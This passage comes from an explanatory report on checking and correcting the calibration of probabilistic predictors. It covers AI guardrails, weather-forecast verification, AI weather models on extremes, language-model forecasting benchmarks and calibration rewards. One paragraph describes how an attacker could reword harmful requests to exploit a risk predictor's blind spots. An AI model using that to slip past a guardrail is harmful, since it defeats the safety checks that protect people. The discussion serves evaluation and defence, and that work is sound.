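In the second row, the guardrail is right to allow the 9,000 actions, but the operator has badly underestimated the loss. In the third row, the decision is wrong. The operator can check the loss estimate by comparing the expected and actual numbers of harmful actions among those allowed, which takes much less data than checking every probability level.

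The blocked actions are harder to check because nobody sees what they would have done. If fewer than 5% of them would have caused harm, the guardrail should have allowed them. To measure that rate, the operator would have to let some of them run, perhaps in a simulated environment.

Zhao and colleagues' method reduces the amount of data needed most when there are many possible outcomes. With seven possible skin conditions and probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 8,008 different forecasts, and full calibration would mean checking each one. If users choose between only a few actions, the data requirement grows much more slowly with the number of outcomes. They tested the method on an image classifier for skin lesions. With an illustrative loss function for treating or not treating a patient, the actual loss was generally much greater than the classifier's probabilities implied, but the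 two almost matched after the correction. The correction also narrowed the gap on 500 randomly generated loss functions. On a 1,000-category image benchmark, the benefit was smaller and overfitting was worse.

They warn that their guarantee holds only on average over a population, so a hospital could rely on it for its patients as a group but couldn't promise anything to an individual patient. It also covers only decision rules that use nothing except the forecast. Suppose 1,000 of the guardrail's 9,000 allowed actions involve toxicology, including 100 of the 180 harmful ones. The guardrail passes the decision test, but blocking all 1,000 toxicology actions would have reduced the loss on them from 2,000 to 1,000. An evaluator would catch this by checking calibration within toxicology.

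### Carrying the result to a new population

Users of a deployed model may ask a different mix of questions from the one its developers tested. The usual statistical remedy is to reweight the test data to resemble the new population, but one source of data often has to serve many populations (Kim and Kern, 2022, slides). *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single multicalibrated predictor can give valid estimates across different target populations.

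The chemistry and history example shows why this can work. If the new population is 90% chemistry and 10% history, 26% of its statements are true. The model that assigns 0.5 to every statement would estimate 50%. A model corrected within each field would assign 0.2 to chemistry statements and 0.8 to history statements, for an average of 26%, without using any outcomes from the new population.

For this to hold, chemistry statements in the new population must be true as often as before, and the mix of statements must change only in ways that the groups capture. Suppose the 20% figure for chemistry averages textbook claims, of which 10% are true, and research claims, of which 30% are true. If users now ask only about research, the corrected model will still assign these claims a probability of 0.2, although 30% of them are true. Checking textbook and research claims as separate groups would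 have prevented that error, but only if the original data included enough of both. Even when the conditions hold, only an average carries over, and it is a poor guide to whether any single answer is true.

### Evidence from language models

Detommaso and colleagues tested multicalibration on four language models with at most about 13 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a given answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "True", relative to "False", as its confidence. They formed groups either by clustering similar questions or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involved mathematics.

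They then measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each of 16 subjects of a multiple-choice exam, averaged over the models. The first column of figures below is the simple mean of their 16 results.

| Correction | Mean of 16 subjects | Law | Ethics | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.178 | 0.026 |
| One adjustment curve for all questions | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
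| Standard multicalibration | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| Modified multicalibration | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The uncorrected figure for law corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.36 between confidence and accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the single curve, which is the same for every subject. The standard algorithm did worse than the curve on average because it overfitted small groups. Detommaso and colleagues' modified version corrects larger sets of predictions at a time and stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. It beat the single curve in all 16 subjects, but usually only slightly.

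The corrected scores also carried little information. On the same exam, the Brier score was 0.30 before correction, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. The modified algorithm, this time using clusters as groups, lowered it only to 0.225. These models are now old, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about what a current system would need.

Other work also suggests that correcting each group separately often adds little. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found that, on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods gave better multicalibration than setting aside part of the data for a multicalibration step. Setting data aside leaves less for training, which may hurt more than the correction helps. Training may also have already made many of the corrections. Multicalibration corrections reduce squared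 error, so a network large enough to represent them can learn them by minimizing that error directly, which is the idea behind *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023).

But evaluators should still check calibration within groups. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* studied models that predict whether a protein mutation causes disease, including one based on a language model trained on protein sequences. It identified several subgroups that needed their own calibration adjustments, which also helped several models separate harmful mutations from harmless ones.

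Developers of a scientist AI have another reason to keep checking separate from correcting. Corrections based on outcomes pull Q toward P*, so they can move it away from P_n, which Bengio and colleagues' theorems require Q to approximate. If Q's predictions are biased for a group, a developer who relies on those theorems should probably look for the cause before correcting the answers.

### Groups and decisions that nobody tested

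All these guarantees depend on someone choosing the groups and decisions in advance. For decisions, the choice of threshold can matter a lot. Suppose each of the guardrail's 9,000 allowed actions has a true risk of 0.02, but the Predictor gives half of them 0.001 and the other half 0.039. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail allows them all, and the Predictor correctly expects 180 harmful actions. A more cautious operator with a threshold of 0.01 would allow only the first half, expecting about 5 harmful actions and getting about 90.

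Testing many more groups requires only moderately more data. With 100 yes-or-no attributes of a question, such as whether it names a chemical, the possible values of any four attributes define about 63 million groups. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 10 groups to 63 million multiplies it by about 8, provided the smallest group stays the same size. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless they have a structure that allows a faster search.

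Rare groups are a much bigger problem. By the same bound, reducing the smallest group from 1% of questions to one in a million multiplies the data requirement by a million. If the sample contains no outcomes for questions about engineered pandemics, a Predictor that always gives those questions a risk of 0.01 will pass, even if they are named as a group.

Deliberate misuse makes this worse, because an attacker can reword a harmful request until the Predictor underestimates its risk. The attacker's requests will therefore be concentrated where the errors are. Detommaso and colleagues caution that their guarantees apply to prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, not to adversarial ones. With a tolerance of 0.05, a predictor can count as multicalibrated while giving arbitrarily bad answers to 5% of the questions in every group, and an attacker may need to find only one of those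 questions.

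## How weather services check their forecasts

Few fields have checked as many probabilities against outcomes as weather forecasting. The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Forecasters chose these probabilities by judgement, and Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes that they could do this reliably. So people can be well calibrated on real questions, at least when they learn the outcome the next day.

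Most weather probabilities now start from an ensemble, a set of forecasts made from slightly different estimates of the current weather. If 10 of 50 forecasts put tomorrow's temperature above 35°C, the ensemble gives that event a probability of 20%.

### One forecast, from issue to scorecard

At midnight UTC on 16 July 2022, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran its 50-member physics-based ensemble. Each member forecast the temperature in London at noon on 19 July, during a heatwave. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the archived forecasts with the outcome and found that London was hotter than any of the 50 members had forecast.

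That miss is weak evidence by itself, because even with a perfect 50-member ensemble, the outcome would be higher than every member's forecast about once in 51 forecasts. Weather services therefore pool many forecasts before judging a model.

Weather services also have to decide what counts as the outcome. For London, Wessel and colleagues used an analysis, which is a service's best estimate of the weather at every point on a grid. An analysis combines measurements with a short model forecast, so it covers places without thermometers but can contain some of the model's errors. ECMWF has checked its machine-learned ensemble against measurements from weather balloons and ground stations as well as against analyses, according to *AIFS ENS becomes operational*.

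Some weeks are harder to forecast than others, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline score for the same days. The baseline can come from climatology (how often the event has happened at that place and time of year), an older model version or another centre's forecasts. ECMWF also tracks headline scores that it adopted with its member states, which makes it harder to switch to a measure that makes its forecasts look better after a bad year.

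Before its upgrade of May 2026, ECMWF ran the new version of its physics-based system in parallel with the old one. It summarised the differences in scorecards, which show where the new version did better or worse, by variable and by lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). ECMWF reported that cloud cover improved by 1–5%, while temperatures near the ground in the tropics got 1–5% worse. Wind speed and rain got 1–3% worse, partly because the ensemble's spread had shrunk. The new version also predicted light rain more often, which slightly worsened the overall rain score, but it did better on rainfall above 10 mm a day. Weighing the gains against the losses required human judgement, and ECMWF switched to the new version on 12 May.

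### How to spot an ensemble that is too narrow

For quantities such as temperature, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier score to the statement "the temperature will be at most z" for every possible z, and adds up the results. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give a version for ensembles of different sizes:

CRPS = average distance from the members to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two different members

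Lower scores are better. Suppose the temperature on a certain kind of day is equally likely to be 26, 28, 30, 32 or 34°C. A wide ensemble has four members, at 27, 29, 31 and 33°C. A narrow ensemble has the same centre but half the spread, with members at 28.5, 29.5, 30.5 and 31.5°C.

| Outcome | CRPS, wide ensemble | CRPS, narrow ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 28 or 32°C | 0.83 | 1.17 |
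| 26 or 34°C | 2.33 | 3.17 |
| Average over all five | 1.33 | 1.77 |

The narrow ensemble scores better on days when the temperature is exactly 30°C and worse on all other days. Its average score is worse, but the average doesn't show why.

A rank histogram counts how often the outcome falls below all the ensemble members, between each neighbouring pair, and above them all. For the wide ensemble, each of these five slots gets 20% of the outcomes, so the histogram is flat. For the narrow one, 40% of outcomes fall below all the members, 40% above them and 20% between them, so the histogram is U-shaped.

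Forecasters also compare the ensemble's spread with the typical error of its average. Here the typical error is about 2.8°C. After the usual correction for having only four members, the ratio of spread to error is about 1.0 for the wide ensemble and 0.5 for the narrow one. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was also too narrow in 2022. For temperatures over land, its ratio was 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 at five days.

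Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that unreliable ensembles can also produce flat histograms. Suppose a four-member ensemble is too warm on 40 winter days, and the outcomes fall evenly into the two lowest slots. On 40 summer days it is too cold, and the outcomes fall evenly into the two highest. On 20 spring days it is too wide, and the outcomes all fall in the middle slot. Each slot then has 20 outcomes, so the histogram is flat even though the ensemble was wrong in all three seasons. Checking each season separately, as in subgroup calibration, would reveal the errors. Hamill also advised allowing for observation errors and, when testing whether a histogram is flat, using cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

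### Machine-learned ensembles

These checks don't depend on how a model produces its forecasts, so researchers could apply them unchanged to models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on the years 1979 to 2018 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, the model refines random noise into a possible state 12 hours ahead. Thirty of these steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise produces a different ensemble member.

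In tests on 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its rank histograms tended to be flat and its spread-to-error ratio was usually close to 1. Price and colleagues also built an ensemble by varying the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier AI model that gives a single forecast. This ensemble was consistently overconfident on the same checks.

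On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The new ensemble has 51 members and improved some measures by up to 20%. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) explains that its training minimises a variant of the CRPS, so a good CRPS partly reflects that training, and the other checks become more important. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports that the physics-based ensemble was still better for wind speed measured at ground stations.

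WeatherNext 2, a newer Google model also trained on the CRPS, combines four separately trained networks. Wessel and colleagues found that its CRPS for land temperatures three days ahead in 2022 was 25% better than the physics-based ensemble's. An operational version of GenCast was 17% better. But a simple statistical correction, fitted to past errors, improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%. Comparing AI with uncorrected physics forecasts therefore exaggerates what a user would gain by switching.

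Tropical cyclones are a harder test because they are rare and intense. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that, for storms from 2023 to 2025, forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones, a specialised 2026 system, were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made at least a day later. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better location probabilities than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. The model still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and its rank histograms showed calibration errors.

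### Training without the strongest storms

Good results on past storms could depend on similar storms in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) using FourCastNet, an AI model that gives single forecasts. For one version, they removed every training sample with very low air pressure (below 988 hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which excluded nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For a control version, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

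For Hurricane Lee in 2023, five copies of each version of the model were run from 51 starting states, giving 255 forecasts per version. In almost all the control forecasts, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, the threshold for Category 5 in these data. The version trained without strong storms always predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and none of its forecasts had the pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. Results for the other storms were similar. When its forecasts began from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

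This version forecast global weather, storm tracks and weaker cyclones about as well as the others. Routine scores would not have revealed the problem, and nothing in the forecasts showed that they were wrong.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of FourCastNet on data with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin, though usually not as well as the full model. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their pressure was just as low, probably because different physics drives them. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong tropical storms in one basin to another, but it couldn't extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones.

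### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied real events beyond the historical range in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, treating each grid cell and time separately, and many cold and wind records. Most of the AI models tested beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast, on temperature over all days. On the records, HRES beat all the AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

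Even an ideal forecast could produce part of this pattern. The AI models in the study gave one value each, and such models are usually trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. In the toy example that average is 30°C, so even a perfect estimate of it is 4°C too low on days that reach 34°C. A forecaster who always predicted 34°C would look perfect on those days. Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, had passed the record, and HRES still performed better.

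*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Zhang also co-authored, found that the ranking depends heavily on the score. HRES tended to do best when the study scored only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by predicting records that didn't happen. One of the scores can penalise a false alarm three times as much as an equally large miss, so it isn't neutral either.

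Ensembles allow a fairer comparison because they can assign a record some probability without predicting it outright. Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles on heat records over land in 2022. The table shows Brier scores and ratios for forecasts three days ahead, and missed records for forecasts up to five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Brier score improvement over physics-based | Records above every member | Observed records ÷ expected records |
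|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models, but it also expected about 39% more records than occurred.

These results depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only about 317,000 were in both. The table uses the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both AI models. With ERA5 as the truth, their advantage shrank, and at some lead times the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. When Wessel and colleagues used data from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI models again scored better. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records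 by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. This comparison is probably the most convincing of the three, since neither AI model had been trained directly on the station data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% on a version of the CRPS that covers only temperatures above the old heat record. When they raised the threshold by two local standard deviations, the advantage grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases passed that threshold, and part of the gain arose because the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied about eight times as many of these extremes as occurred. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. It scored better overall because it gave less probability to extremes that didn't happen. For wind, the AI advantage was smaller and less consistent.

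These findings are compatible with the cyclone experiment. As Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, a local record may resemble weather the model has seen elsewhere, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones worldwide from the training data. Forecasting a local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than the cyclone experiment.

### What the routine depends on

Weather services have a great many similar cases to check their forecasts against. With 351,848 land grid cells and one forecast a day, Wessel and colleagues had about 128 million temperature outcomes a year for each lead time. Neighbouring cells share the same weather, so the number of independent cases is far smaller, but still large enough to check calibration for fairly rare events. A general question-answering system such as the proposed Predictor would get questions that differ in subject, wording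 and difficulty. An evaluator would have to decide which questions are similar enough to pool, and might find none similar to a question about an unprecedented disaster.

Weather services also learn what happened within days of a forecast, so they can find an error, correct the model and test it again within a season. A general system could get feedback this fast on forecasts of next week's news, but not on forecasts of rain in 2030.

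Thermometers provide measurements that don't depend on the forecast. Questions about someone's intentions have no comparable measurement, and another language model used as the judge may share the system's errors. The disagreement over heat records shows how much this can matter even for something as measurable as temperature.

Fixed baselines are the easiest part of weather services' practice to copy. An evaluator can archive a system's answers before the outcomes are known and score an older version on the same questions. But one-off questions have no equivalent of climatology, so someone has to choose which past events to use for the base rate.

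## AI forecasters on new and unfamiliar questions

Language models now forecast elections, interest rates, drug approvals and football matches, and are the closest existing systems to a general Predictor. They are harder to test than weather models because their training data covers much of the internet. A model trained in 2026 can give a 2024 event a probability of 0.99 just by recalling the outcome. To test how a model handles questions it can't look up, an evaluator needs questions whose answers were absent from its training data, and must keep those answers out of any text the model can access during the test.

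### Keeping the answers out

The safest method is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, because outcomes that don't exist yet can't leak. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. However, the scores can take months, and models tested at different times answer different questions.

The quicker alternative is a backtest. The evaluator picks a past date after the model's training cutoff, poses questions as of that date, limits the model's search to material published by then, and scores the forecasts immediately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways information about the outcomes can still reach the model.

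The choice of questions can leak their answers. Suppose that in October 2026 a developer collects questions that already have answers and asks a forecaster to answer them as if it were July. The list can include "Will the central bank cut rates before the end of 2027?" only if the bank has already cut rates, because a "no" could not be confirmed until the end of 2027. A forecaster who noticed this could answer correctly without knowing any economics. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that the evaluator could already have resolved, whatever the answer.

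Writing questions from later news articles also distorts which questions get asked. If a company shuts down in 2024, journalists write less about it afterwards. A program that generates questions from 2025 articles will therefore produce few about the company's 2025 results, even though forecasters in 2024 would have had good reason to ask about them.

Search engines can also leak information about later events, even with a date limit. An old web address may show updated text, and the ranking of results can reflect what happened later. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a date-limited search returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

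Developers have responded by combining several filters. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, limited search results by date, used a language model to check them for leaks, cut off data tools at the forecast date, and blocked the websites that publish the answers. When he audited the results, he found a residual leakage rate of 1.5%.

### A backtest set in July 2026

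In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) posed 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026. One was whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter would exceed 0.6%, the first estimate for the previous quarter. The quarter had ended by 1 July, but the estimate came out on 13 August. For scheduled releases like this, a fixed rule set the threshold from values published before July, so the threshold could not depend on the outcome. Another 33 questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events.

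Each model answered in four settings. In the first, it had no tools. In the second, it could search an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, plus old versions of Wikipedia articles. In the third, it could search the live web, but another language model, which did not see the question or its answer, screened every page for later information. The fourth, full setting combined the archive and the screened web. The screener withheld 16% of pages. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found only 14 that it had wrongly let through.

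The selection of questions was less strict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some were written with the outcomes visible. All the questions also had to be settled by 17 September, though some had deadlines as late as the end of December. A question with a December deadline could qualify only if something settled it early, which usually means the event had happened. The late deadline therefore leaks information about the answer, as in the central bank example.

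The scores use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 50. Since 62% of the answers were "yes", a forecaster who always said 0.62 would have scored about 51.5.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
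| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

The low scores without tools suggest that the models hadn't memorised the outcomes. The models got most of the benefit of searching from the archive, which contains only pages captured before the forecast date, so leaks from the live web can't explain much of that benefit. But small leaks could affect the ranking. If a model with GPT-6 Astra's score learned the answers to a random 3% of the questions, its Brier Index would rise by about 0.6, which is more than Astra's lead over DeepSeek.

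Even the best score, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score of about 0.173, was modest compared with the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 0.5. Averaged over the models, the Brier Index was 63 for health but only about 50 for weather and 49 for culture.

Searching helped when the decisive evidence was already public. Without tools, the models gave a 60–83% chance that the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate in July. After they found reports of a split vote and rising inflation, none gave a hold more than a 30% chance, and the bank raised the rate. But it couldn't help when the published consensus was wrong. The models gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Because all the models made the same error, averaging their answers would not have removed it.

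With both sources, GPT-6 Astra's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.058 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.110, although their accuracy was similar. With 287 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster of about this accuracy would get an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's result is consistent with good calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is probably too large to be chance. Neither estimate is precise, because each model answered each question only once per setting, and many questions depended on the same economic and political events that summer.

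### Markets and superforecasters as baselines

The market price at the time of a forecast is a hard baseline to beat because it combines what many traders know. Wang and colleagues had such prices for 54 questions and blocked the models from prediction-market sites. With both sources available, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Without tools, all eight scored below the market. This is good evidence that searching closes much of the gap, but 54 questions are too few to show that any model is better than the market.

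Ding, Guo and Xu ran a live test that summer.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) describes how four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. None beat the betting market's Brier score, though the best came within 0.002 of it. The assistants' probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 or higher with the market's, so their good scores may depend heavily on odds they had read.

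All four assistants were underconfident about their top picks, with calibration errors from 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.116 for Claude Opus 4.8. But with only 104 matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of roughly 0.08 by chance. Favourites also won more often than the market expected, which made any forecaster who followed the odds look underconfident. One tournament can't show whether this would happen again.

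Models on ForecastBench are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had.

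The announcement came with large caveats. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and models that answered different questions, using a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the continued use of the 2024 baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of superforecasters, but the institute concedes the point and plans to collect a new round of human forecasts. Rankings can also change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was in April. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports that the superforecaster median was still first on the separate tournament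 leaderboard in July, with a Brier Index of 69.3.

Many of these scores also owe a good deal to market forecasts, because ForecastBench entrants can see the market price for some questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given. After he corrected for the number of tests, none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin. Murphy compared four outside systems with a baseline that used no language model. It repeated the market price where there was one and otherwise gave a base rate. None of the four beat it by a statistically significant margin. His own system did, by 3.4 points on the Brier Index, but not on the market questions alone.

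The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, avoids the frozen baseline because people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. AI systems can therefore compete with strong human forecasters on the usual kinds of questions. It is less clear whether this skill carries over to other kinds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

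### When a correction meets new questions

A developer can often repair a model's calibration without retraining it. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one, and isotonic regression does the same with a step function. If events the model gave a probability of 0.9 happened 70% of the time on past questions, the correction turns 0.9 into 0.7. This works fully only if the model makes the same mistakes on new questions. If events it gives 0.9 happen 90% of the time on new questions, the correction makes its forecasts 0.2 too low. If they happen 40% of the time, the corrected forecasts are still 0.3 too high.

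Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that the calibration of image and text classifiers got worse as the test data moved further from the training data, and that recalibrating on familiar data didn't fix this. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that newer architectures were more robust, so the 2019 results are a poor guide to how much calibration will worsen in a current model. But they are still a good reason to test a recalibration method on data unlike the data used to fit it.

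Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, ran such a test on forecasts. They fitted corrections on questions from Polymarket and Metaculus, then applied them to later questions from those two platforms and to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. They also built their own corrector, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that reads the question as well as the original forecast. These are the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B:

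| Correction | ECE, Polymarket and Metaculus | ECE, Kalshi | Brier score, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.097 | 0.238 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.251 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 | 0.244 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.228 |

Both standard corrections helped on the familiar platforms but made calibration worse on Kalshi. The new calibrator improved calibration on Kalshi, perhaps because it can treat two questions differently even when the original forecasts are the same. But the Kalshi questions are only mildly different from those on the familiar platforms, since Dai and colleagues used similar topic and trading-volume filters to choose them. A Brier score of 0.228 is also not much better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5.

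The calibrator also returns a distribution over the event's probability instead of a single number. It can't learn how wide that distribution should be from outcomes alone, because a narrow distribution and a wide one that both average 0.6 get the same score whether or not the event happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on how much human forecasters disagreed or, for Polymarket, how much the price moved. The resulting widths predicted the size of the errors better than the language models' self-reported confidence did. This could help a user see which forecasts are unreliable, but the widths are only as informative as the human disagreement used to train them.

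### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the model itself to give better probabilities. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The model's stated confidence does not affect this reward, so the reward does not penalize a model for claiming to be 99% sure of every answer.

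Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. Suppose an answer has a probability s of being correct and the model states a confidence of p. The expected reward is

s − [s(1 − s) + (p − s)²]

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence p equals s, the answer's chance of being correct, and its maximum is s². Since s² grows with s, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its actual chance of being correct. An equally weighted log penalty would instead reward the model for giving up on hard questions. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0.

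*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards. In their own method, the model gives a probability twice. Before reasoning, it estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the reward compares that estimate with the share of its sampled answers that were correct. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is correct. They trained on mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested on other mathematics problems and three unfamiliar sets: difficult science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). The table gives the ECE of their 30-billion-parameter model.

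| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Rewarding only correctness made calibration worse on every set, most of all on two of the unfamiliar ones. Both calibration rewards more than reversed this decline. The mathematics results are probably slightly too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report.

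On SimpleQA, the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, and even the CALIBER-trained model was heavily overconfident. An ECE of 0.942 implies that the model trained only for correctness had an average confidence of about 99%. After CALIBER training, the average was still about 45%. The CALIBER model's Brier score was 0.214, worse than the roughly 0.05 it would have got by always stating 5% confidence. Tests on mathematics alone would not have revealed this overconfidence.

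*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration from knowledge more clearly, using questions from biology. Models were given the results of related experiments and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three times out of four. But their probabilities were generally too low, so their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering 0.5.

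Part of that failure may come from the test's design. Igoe and colleagues made half of the hypotheses true, and a model without this information could reasonably have started from a lower base rate. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. Training an open model with a proper scoring rule improved both calibration and rankings.

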